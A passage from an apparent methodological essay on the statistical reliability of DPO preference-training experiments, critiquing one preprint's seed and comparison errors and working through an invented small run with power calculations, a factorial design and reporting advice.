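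The 0.5B and 7B results predate the fix, as do the 3B scores under two extraction rules discussed below. The 1.5B results on MATH and general knowledge probably do too. The 0.0 spreads at 0.5B and 7B in the main results are therefore not evidence of stability.

Even the 3B reruns are doubtful, because with seed 42 DPO and SimPO scored 16.45 and 6.90 per cent, exactly as they had before the fix. A new data order would be unlikely to reproduce both scores, so these may be the old runs. Even if they are, the 4-point difference between the two DPO scores would still reflect two data orders.

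The fault also affected the experiment that produced the 2.27, which compared 20 loss functions with five seeds each. For 12 of these loss functions, the final training loss was byte-identical across all five seeds. Yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20. Identical models that always choose the most likely token should give identical answers, and the preprint does not explain the discrepancy or say whether ordinary DPO was among the 12.

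The evaluation software is a possible cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt can produce different outputs when a server groups it with different numbers of other requests. The batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects the rounding. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and the three identical scores of 51.18 are evidence against it, so the 2.27 is not a reliable estimate of how much DPO training varies between seeds.

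### Twenty losses and the problem of multiple comparisons

Li used these 100 runs to ask whether any of 19 alternative losses beats ordinary DPO. For each alternative, Welch's t-test divides the difference in mean accuracy by its standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

The best alternative was ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model. It averaged 53.89 per cent, 4.12 points above DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.60. The t-value for this difference is 4.12 / √(0.60²/5 + 2.27²/5) = 3.9. If ORPO and DPO were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time (p = 0.013).

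That would normally count as significant, but Li made 19 such tests. If every alternative were exactly as good as DPO, each test would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing p < 0.05. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5 per cent:

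0.05 / 19 = 0.0026

ORPO's result does not pass. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains, but a non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal. Without the correction, the 95 per cent confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points. Li also claims an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations would require about 25 runs of each method, even at the uncorrected threshold. With five runs each, a spread of 2.27 points and the corrected threshold, the true difference would have to be about eight points to give the same chance of detection.

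Because the losses are byte-identical, the five runs may have produced the same model. If so, they amount to one training run, and the p-value does not measure whether an advantage would hold after retraining.

The corrected three-seed runs give a better comparison for IPO, which beat DPO with every seed, by 2.7 to 3.8 points. A paired t-test gives p = 0.010, just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for comparing DPO with the other four methods in the table. The choice of loss may therefore change scores by more than the roughly one point that Li attributes to it, at least when nobody tunes the settings.

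It is also unclear what some of the 20 losses were. The preprint describes ODPO as online DPO, but the project page for oxRL, the software used in the study, describes it as DPO with an offset added to the margin.

### Seed variation in other DPO studies

Other researchers report both smaller and larger spreads. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, both for ordinary DPO and for a variant that scored 3.9 to 4.6 points higher. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) reports that its own variant's advantage on GSM8K is about 14 times the pooled standard deviation. Some differences between methods are therefore much larger than seed noise, but repeating runs cannot show whether the weaker method had suitable settings.

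How much results vary depends on the measure as well as the method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examines how training changes the political positions that models agree with. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score over three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across three models and five training sequences. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed.

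Comparing two methods within each seed can remove variation that they share. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to describe its own internal activity. Over five seeds, DPO scored an average of 0.089 higher than SFT on capturing the gist, and the standard deviation of the gains was 0.010.

A small pilot in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared two ways of selecting DPO prompts for a 1.5B model and found differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 across three seeds. The mean of 0.023 is about twice its standard error of 0.011. But with only three seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not establish which selection method is better.

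Some studies vary the seed only when the finished model generates answers. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a DPO model scored 76.09 per cent on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 0.88 points over five seeds. On AMC23, a test of 40 competition problems, the standard deviation was 3.95 points. These standard deviations measure the randomness of sampling from one model and exclude variation from retraining it.

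### The change of ranking at 7 billion parameters

In Li's most striking result, the order of the methods almost reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The main results use strict matching, which counts an answer only if the model gives the correct number in the prescribed format. Flexible extraction takes the last number in the response, whatever the format. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the corrected averages at 1.5B.

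| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict matching, the correlation between the methods' rankings at 1.5B and 7B is −0.9. Under flexible extraction, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7B and the order at 1.5B stays the same, so the correlation becomes −0.3. Much of the reversal therefore depends on the scoring rule, but SFT falls from first at 1.5B to last at 7B under both rules.

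Li attributes SimPO's higher score under strict matching to exceptionally good formatting. Another explanation is that the SimPO model often gave the right answer in the right format and then wrote more text containing other numbers. Reading a sample of its responses would show which explanation is correct.

The use of LoRA may also explain the change of ranking, because Li trained the 7B models with LoRA and the smaller ones in full. To test this, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3B and found little difference from full training. But Li did not run full training at 7B, where the ranking changed, so the test does not settle whether LoRA contributed to the change. The LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO at 3B, 18.04 and 6.90 per cent, are also identical to those from the original full training, and Li does not comment on this in the preprint.

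### When the scoring rule decides whether DPO helped

The scoring rule had the largest effect at 3 billion parameters. The untrained model rarely used the required format, so it solved 10.7 per cent of the problems under strict matching but 62.9 per cent under flexible extraction.

| 3B model | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
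| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |

DPO raised the model's score by 5.8 points under strict matching and lowered it by 20.0 points under flexible extraction. Strict matching measures both mathematical skill and formatting, so the gain may come entirely from more answers being in the expected form. The loss could mean that the model reasons worse or that it now adds numbers after the answer. Neither score alone is enough to tell whether the model's mathematical skill changed.

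Formatting also distorts comparisons between model sizes. Under strict matching, the untrained 3B model did far worse than the untrained 1.5B model, which scored 31.2 per cent. Li attributes a 67.9-point gain in DPO's score between 3B and 7B to model scale, but the tables show a gap of 42.1 points between these DPO models under flexible extraction.

### Results outside the training task

At 1.5B parameters, five methods (SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO) differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K. The best of them, SGRPO, is a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates new answers during training. On the competition problems in MATH, the same methods differed by only 0.54 points, scoring between 26.50 and 27.04 per cent.

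With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The order of the methods on MATH is therefore uninformative, and chance is enough to explain the rise of SimPO from last place to second that Li observed. The small range of scores is more meaningful. It suggests that the methods, which were trained only on GSM8K problems, changed how the model handled that kind of question more than its general mathematical ability.

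Three tests of general knowledge and common sense gave a similar result. The untrained model averaged 59.30 per cent, and the trained models ranged from 59.01 to 59.48. A team that evaluates DPO only on the task it trained for can therefore find large differences between methods that disappear on other tests.

### What remains when each method is tuned

Li gave all the methods in the main comparison a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, although the best rate can differ between methods and model sizes. SimPO shows how much an unsuitable setting may matter. Its loss is:

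L = −ln σ( β × ( ln π(c|x) / |c| − ln π(r|x) / |r| ) − γ )

Here |c| and |r| are the response lengths in tokens, and γ is a target for the margin. With Li's values, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, reaching the target requires a difference of 5 nats per token, which means a typical token of the chosen response must be about 148 times as likely as one of the rejected response. The gradient weight starts at 0.62 and is still 0.60 when the difference reaches 1 nat per token, so training continues at nearly its initial strength long after the model has learned the preference. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also finds SimPO's β and γ difficult to set and proposes a loss with a single parameter derived from the data.

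*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tuned eight methods separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. On summaries of Reddit posts by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven methods had win rates between 90.2 and 92.6 per cent, and ASFT had 87.2 per cent. SimPO reached 91.6 per cent, so a small model alone does not make SimPO fail. Each win rate comes from 500 comparisons and has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which makes the top seven practically indistinguishable.

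Tuning had a larger effect than the choice of method. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, and adding and tuning one raised win rates on the summaries by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. The best and worst of the eight tuned methods were only 5.4 points apart. On AlpacaEval 2, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same change added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

One difference that remained at 8B was between pairwise and pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, such as those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Pointwise losses raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected response's score independently. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise methods won between 19.0 and 21.5 per cent of comparisons, and the four pointwise methods won between 13.5 and 17.3 per cent. The same gap appeared with Mistral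 7B, but the results for a 3B model trained on the same chat data were mixed.

To test the 8B result, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. The actual division gave the largest difference, so p = 1/70 = 0.014, the smallest value this test can produce. They suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of all responses to a prompt without improving their order. The reported errors on AlpacaEval 2 are about as large as its 805 prompts alone would produce, so they probably do not include variation between training seeds.

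The differences between the pairwise methods were small enough that DPO remains a reasonable default. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a similar result for writing product reviews, where IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO.

New losses often have an extra setting to tune, which can make them look better than they are. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method beats DPO and SimPO with three models. The method has a parameter α and becomes SimPO at α = 0. Searching over α as well as SimPO's settings, with α = 0 included, therefore gives a best score at least as high as searching over SimPO's settings alone, even if α has no real effect. Trying more configurations also raises the best score by chance, as reporting the best of several seeds does.

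Retraining the selected configurations with new seeds removes this advantage. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) does this for GAPO, another alternative to SimPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The researchers fixed the settings of both methods, trained with three new seeds, and reported the development seed separately. GAPO beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on the new seeds.

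## What one small run can and cannot show: a worked example

This example uses an invented run of a size that many teams can afford. A team takes a 1-billion-parameter model after SFT and trains it with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, using one seed. One epoch at batch size 32 takes about 62 steps. An LLM judge compares the DPO model's answers with the SFT model's on 200 test prompts and prefers the DPO model's answer on 112, a win rate of 56 per cent.

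Real projects can be smaller still. In their student project *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (2025), Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on UltraFeedback and on three restyled versions of it, and calculated each win rate from 50 prompts.

### What 200 prompts can detect

Another 200 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different win rate. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of a win rate p from n prompts is:

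SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error for the invented run is 3.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.9 points, to each side of 56 per cent, from 49.1 to 62.9 per cent. This interval includes 50 per cent, the win rate expected if the two models were equally good. Two equally good models would produce a result at least this far from 50 per cent about one time in ten. With the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the interval around 56 per cent would be ±3.4 points and would exclude 50 per cent.

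Related prompts make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives, because ten paraphrases of one question carry less information than ten separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing, who found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

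Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, reaching 80 per cent power at a true win rate of p takes about this many prompts:

n = ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

| True win rate (%) | Prompts for 80% power | Power with 200 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 4,900 | 9 |
| 55 | 780 | 29 |
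| 60 | 190 | 81 |
| 65 | 85 | 99 |

Two hundred prompts are therefore enough to detect a true win rate of 60 per cent, but not one of 55 per cent. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, includes a similar calculation, in which detecting a 65 per cent win rate with 90 per cent power requires 114 judgements.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 200 prompts, a win rate has to be about 57 per cent to differ significantly from 50. If the true rate is 55 per cent, every significant win overstates the model's 5-point advantage by about 40 per cent or more.

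Judge errors are a separate problem, because more prompts do not average them out. If the judge agrees with people's preference 80 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote the preferred answer, a true win rate of 60 per cent appears as 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent. Reversing the calculation gives (56 − 20) / 0.6 = 60, but also divides the uncertainty by 0.6, which turns ±6.9 points into ±11.5.

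*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction based on a small calibration set with human labels. In a test on Chatbot Arena data with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the judge's raw verdicts distorted the ranking produced by human votes, and the correction recovered that ranking more accurately. A team with 200 prompts could label 50 of the comparisons by hand, which would at least show whether the judge disagrees with people most of the time.

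### Why both arms should answer the same prompts

A win rate over the SFT model compares both models on the same prompts. The choice of prompts matters again when a team trains two versions, or arms, and compares their win rates over the SFT model. Suppose a second arm wins 100 of 200 comparisons, a win rate six percentage points below the first arm's. If each arm had its own 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 5.0 points.

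Now suppose both arms answered the same 200 prompts. They get the same verdict on 150 of them, the better arm alone wins on 31, and the other arm alone wins on 19. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(31 + 19 − 12²/200) / 200 = 3.5 points

The 150 shared verdicts cancel when one arm's score is subtracted from the other's. In general, the variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive when both arms tend to win on the same prompts. Without shared prompts, matching this precision would take about 400 prompts per arm.

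Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's score. The invented example fits that rule, since 3.5 points is also the standard error of a single arm. Readers can use the rule to put a rough error bar on published comparisons that lack one.

Wang also separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, but in paired comparisons that was usually the larger of the two. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, if two models score near 50 per cent, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and pairing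 with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Why more prompts do not remove seed noise

All of these intervals describe the one model that the team trained, and another seed would have produced a different model. This example assumes that the true win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is within the range that earlier studies measured. In *Learning Where It Matters*, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate had a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.48 points for GAPO and 1.40 for SimPO. Training was less stable in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where repeated LoRA runs differed only in the initial LoRA weights and the order of the data. The variation between those runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-item benchmark.

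The table shows how seed noise widens the interval around a win rate of 56 per cent.

| Test prompts | Prompt noise only | With seed noise, one run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±7.9 |
| 805 | ±3.4 | ±5.2 |
| 4,900 | ±1.4 | ±4.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.9 |

With 200 prompts, seed noise adds little to the uncertainty, so adding prompts is the best way to reduce it. With 4,900, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having trained only once. If a team compares two arms with one run each, seed noise from both runs makes the difference uncertain by about ±5.5 points (1.96 × √2 × 2), however many prompts the team uses.

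To save compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating training noise from how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints of a single run. In a short DPO run, this would probably underestimate the noise, because the checkpoints all share the same data order and, if the learning rate falls to zero, the last ones are nearly identical.

### How choosing the best run inflates its score

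Suppose the team had trained nine equally good configurations, scored each on its own 200 prompts and reported the best score. That score would be about 5 points too high on average. The highest of nine draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, and each score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which gives 1.49 × 3.5 = 5.2. If the true score were 51 per cent, the team would typically report about 56 per cent.

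*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auction theory, and applies it to model leaderboards. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports consistently inflated scores when researchers tuned a system and then reported the score of the best version. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct the inflation, because it is centred on the inflated score.

Scoring all nine configurations on the same prompts reduces the inflation, because an easy set of prompts raises all the scores together. If the verdicts of any two configurations have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 5.2 points to 3.7. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) makes the same point about software that selects machine-learning models automatically. For about 40 candidates and 6,000 test rows, it multiplies a standard error of 0.56 points by 2.72 to estimate an inflation of 1.5 points. That multiplier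 is approximate and too high (the exact value for 40 independent candidates is about 2.2), and the shared test rows lower the true inflation further.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) found that, in experiments on image and language classification, tuning on the test set hardly changed the ranking of models, and the inflation in scores was often small compared with other noise. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10, has 10,000 test images, 50 times as many as 200 prompts, so sampling errors are about seven times smaller at the same score. The result is reassuring for large test sets, but it does not carry over to a DPO run with 200 prompts.

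Seed noise further inflates the score of the configuration selected as best. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of nine equally good configurations, each tested on separate prompts, looks 6.0 points better than it is. About 4.6 of those points come from lucky prompts and 1.5 from a lucky seed. Testing the winner on new prompts removes the 4.6 points, but removing the other 1.5 requires retraining it with new seeds.

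### A better experiment at a similar scale

A more informative experiment with the same model and the same 2,000 pairs would vary both label quality and the number of training steps. The team would keep the original labels in half the runs and, in the other half, swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30 per cent of the pairs. It would train on each version of the data for either one epoch (62 steps) or four (250 steps), making four cells.

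Deliberately swapping labels avoids the need to find existing errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows that a single label provides little evidence of whether it is wrong. If correct and reversed labels are equally common and m is the true margin, even the best possible test errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|m|). For a pair on which 70 per cent of people agree, the test errs 30 per cent of the time. The original labels may contain errors too, so "clean" here only means that the team added none.

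One precedent at this scale is *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which tests Pythia-1B with up to 40 per cent of the preferences flipped and scores it on clean data. It flips the pairs most likely to be mislabelled according to a noise model, rather than random pairs. How the pairs are chosen affects the result. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Pythia-2.8B trained with ordinary DPO ranked 63.3 per cent of pairs correctly without flips and 57.0 per cent at the highest rate of random flips. When the flips depended on response length, accuracy was between 51.7 and 54.3 per cent at every rate. Random flips therefore show how much careless labelling reduces accuracy, but they probably understate the damage from a systematic bias.

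The example also varies the number of training steps, because the flipped arm could do worse after 62 steps merely because it has learned less. At the start of training, each flipped pair tends to cancel a correct one, so with 30 per cent flips the average update is only 40 per cent as strong. If that explains the gap, longer training should let the flipped arm catch up.

The team first tries three learning rates in each cell, scoring them on 200 development prompts. It then uses the best rate in each cell to train models with three new seeds, and tests the resulting 12 models on 805 new prompts. The extra seeds are especially important when labels are flipped. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports three runs of Llama 2 with different seeds and 40 per cent of the labels flipped, though with ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO. One run showed no damage, one lost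 11 per cent, and one collapsed.

Two checks test the pipeline itself. They follow *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which includes a null test on two samples from the same model and positive controls with a known effect.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| SFT model against itself, with newly sampled answers | The judge or the scoring code favours one side |
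| DPO with every label reversed | Any DPO training would have produced the gain |
| Same prompts and responses in clean and flipped arms | The arms differ in content as well as labels |
| A complete learning-rate schedule for each step count | The short run scores lower because it stopped mid-schedule |
| Three learning rates in every cell | One cell had an unsuitable setting |
| Three new seeds per cell | The result came from one lucky run |
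| 805 fresh test prompts | The winning learning rate suited the development prompts by chance |

Training for four epochs uses each pair four times, so this design cannot separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of repetition. Separating them would require another arm trained for one epoch on 8,000 different pairs. Two hundred development prompts are also too few to identify the best of three similar learning rates, although they are usually enough to rule out a very bad one.

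Suppose the average win rates over the SFT model, again invented, are:

| | 62 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 58% | 62% |
| 30% flipped | 53% | 51% |

Flipping the labels causes a drop of (5 + 11) / 2 = 8 points, averaged over both step counts. The extra steps add (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 point, averaged over both label conditions. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of extra steps depends on the labels, is 4 − (−2) = 6 points.

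If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points and any two models' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, each average effect is uncertain by about ±3 points and the interaction by about ±6. These margins account for estimating the seed noise from only 12 runs. The harm from flipped labels is clear, the average effect of extra steps could be zero, and the interaction is borderline. This design is more efficient than two separate experiments because all 12 runs contribute to each average effect.

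The team should decide on these three comparisons before looking at the results. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons whenever an experiment has more than two models. The correction can change conclusions even on large benchmarks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

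### What it would cost

The 12 search runs, the 12 final runs and three short runs with reversed labels process 126,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. This is 63 times as much training as the original run, but it still takes little compute. Mahadik and colleagues used 153 H100 GPU-hours for nine runs of 258,622 pairs each with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, or about 0.24 seconds per pair. Li's DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters took 20 minutes each, or about one second per pair if each micro-batch held one pair. At these speeds, the training would take between 8 and 35 GPU-hours.

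Li also reports 5 to 30 minutes of evaluation per checkpoint, which adds 2 to 14 hours for 27 models. At Li's price of about $3 per GPU-hour, the whole experiment would cost roughly $30 to $150. Judging every comparison in both orders adds about 30,000 judge calls, which could cost more than the training if the judge is a commercial model.

### From results to claims

Even a single small run can show that an effect occurs, as the one-prompt experiments on likelihood displacement did, and can reveal the direction of a large effect. It can also expose a faulty pipeline, for example when reversed labels give the same win rate as the original ones, or when three seeds give identical scores.

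The table contrasts six common claims with wordings that the invented results would support. The entries for "DPO does not help" and "Method A beats method B" use additional invented results.

| Overstated | Supportable |
|---|---|
| DPO works. | One DPO run won 56% of 200 comparisons with its SFT model (95% interval 49 to 63), so the two may be equally good. |
| DPO does not help. | With one learning rate and one seed, DPO won 51% of 200 comparisons (44 to 58). We did not tune it. |
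| Clean data matters more than steps. | Flipping 30% of the labels cost 8 points (±3). Training four times as long changed the win rate by 1 point (±3). |
| More steps hurt. | With flipped labels, the win rate was 53% after one epoch and 51% after four, a difference that noise could explain. |
| Method A beats method B. | After equal searches, A's win rate over three seeds was 6 points higher than B's (1 to 11). |
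| This holds for larger models. | We observed this at 1 billion parameters and tested no other size. |

**"DPO works."** The redesigned experiment supports a stronger statement than the original run did. Its models trained on the original labels won 58 and 62 per cent of comparisons, both far enough above 50 to exclude an even split. The claim would still apply only to this judge and these prompts, and a length-controlled win rate would be needed to show that the models had not just learned to write longer answers.

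If the run shows no benefit from DPO, the reason may only be that the model hardly changed, for instance because the learning-rate warm-up was longer than the run. Measuring the KL divergence from the reference model would show whether training changed the model at all. If it didn't, the run provides no evidence about the value of the data or the method.

To claim that DPO makes no practical difference, a team needs an equivalence test, and it must decide beforehand the largest difference it would ignore. To show that a win rate is within 3 percentage points of 50 per cent, it needs about 2,400 prompts for 80 per cent power, even if the true rate is exactly 50 per cent and there is no seed noise.

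Whether clean data matters more than the number of training steps depends on how much each is changed, because the two have no common unit. The team flipped 30 per cent of the labels and trained four times as long, and other choices could reverse the order. With 2 per cent flipped, the label effect might be undetectable, while a run of five steps would probably make the number of steps look decisive. The result is useful to a team that faces roughly this choice, such as whether to spend its budget on checking labels or on longer training.

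**"More steps hurt."** The 2-point drop with flipped labels and the 4-point rise with the original labels are each uncertain by about ±4.4 points. Showing harm would require a decline across several seeds, at a learning rate that suits the longer run. Scores at intermediate checkpoints would help distinguish a steady decline from one bad final result.

When two runs use different settings, the effect of those settings can easily be mistaken for a difference between methods or datasets. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira measured win rates over the base model of 82 per cent after DPO on ordinary UltraFeedback and 26 per cent after DPO on a flattering version. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 prompts. But the ordinary run used β = 0.1 for two epochs, while the flattering one used β = 0.0075 for at most 100 steps with tighter gradient clipping. They acknowledge that these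 differences confound the comparison, so the style of the data may explain only part of the gap.

The three restyled datasets used the same settings, so comparisons between them are fairer. The authoritative style scored 54 per cent and the persuasive style 40. If these scores are treated as coming from independent samples of 50, the 14-point difference has an uncertainty of about ±19 points, so the order of the two styles could be due to chance.

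**"This holds for larger models."** The evidence on whether small models predict the results of larger ones is mixed, and most of it comes from pretraining. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to the training data had very similar effects on large models and on models trained with up to 175 times less compute, but models 370 times smaller were poor predictors. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), based on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small runs with standard learning rates can rank datasets wrongly. When the small runs used much lower learning rates, the correlation between their rankings and those of the larger models was above 0.92.

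That remedy may not suit a short DPO run. After 62 steps at a very low learning rate, every arm could still be almost identical to the SFT model, in which case an evaluation on 805 prompts would not tell them apart. In Li's study, increasing the model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters also changed the ranking of training methods, although the effects of data may carry over better across model sizes.

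*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that only experiments on larger models can establish whether results from small models hold at scale. For the invented experiment, the smallest such test would be to repeat the two 62-step cells, with original and flipped labels, on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The larger model would need its own learning-rate search.

### What to report

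- **Starting point:** the model, its SFT checkpoint, and the source, number and known label errors of the pairs.
- **Training:** β, the learning rate and its schedule, batch size, epochs, the actual number of steps, numerical precision, and whether the loss divides log-ratios by length.
- **Search:** every configuration tried, including failed runs, and the prompts that decided between them.
- **Seeds:** the score for each seed, and confirmation that changing the seed changed the order of the data.
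- **Movement:** the KL divergence from the reference model and the change in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities.
- **Test prompts:** their number and source, any groups of related prompts, and whether they played a part in selecting the model.
- **Judge:** the model and its version, the prompt, the order of answers, the treatment of ties, any link to the model that labelled the pairs, and agreement with a sample of human verdicts.
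- **Answers:** the sampling temperature, the token limit, and the average length before and after DPO.
- **Win rate:** the named comparator, the raw and length-controlled figures, and a confidence interval for each.
- **Difference between arms:** the size of the difference, its paired interval and p-value, the number of prompts, and the number of comparisons made. Chandrahas's software produces most of this in one sentence from a table of results per question.
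- **Selected models:** the score that decided the selection and, beside it, a held-out score with its standard error, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) recommends.
- **Controls:** the SFT model's win rate against itself and the result with reversed labels.
- **Scope:** the model sizes, datasets and kinds of prompt that the experiment covered.
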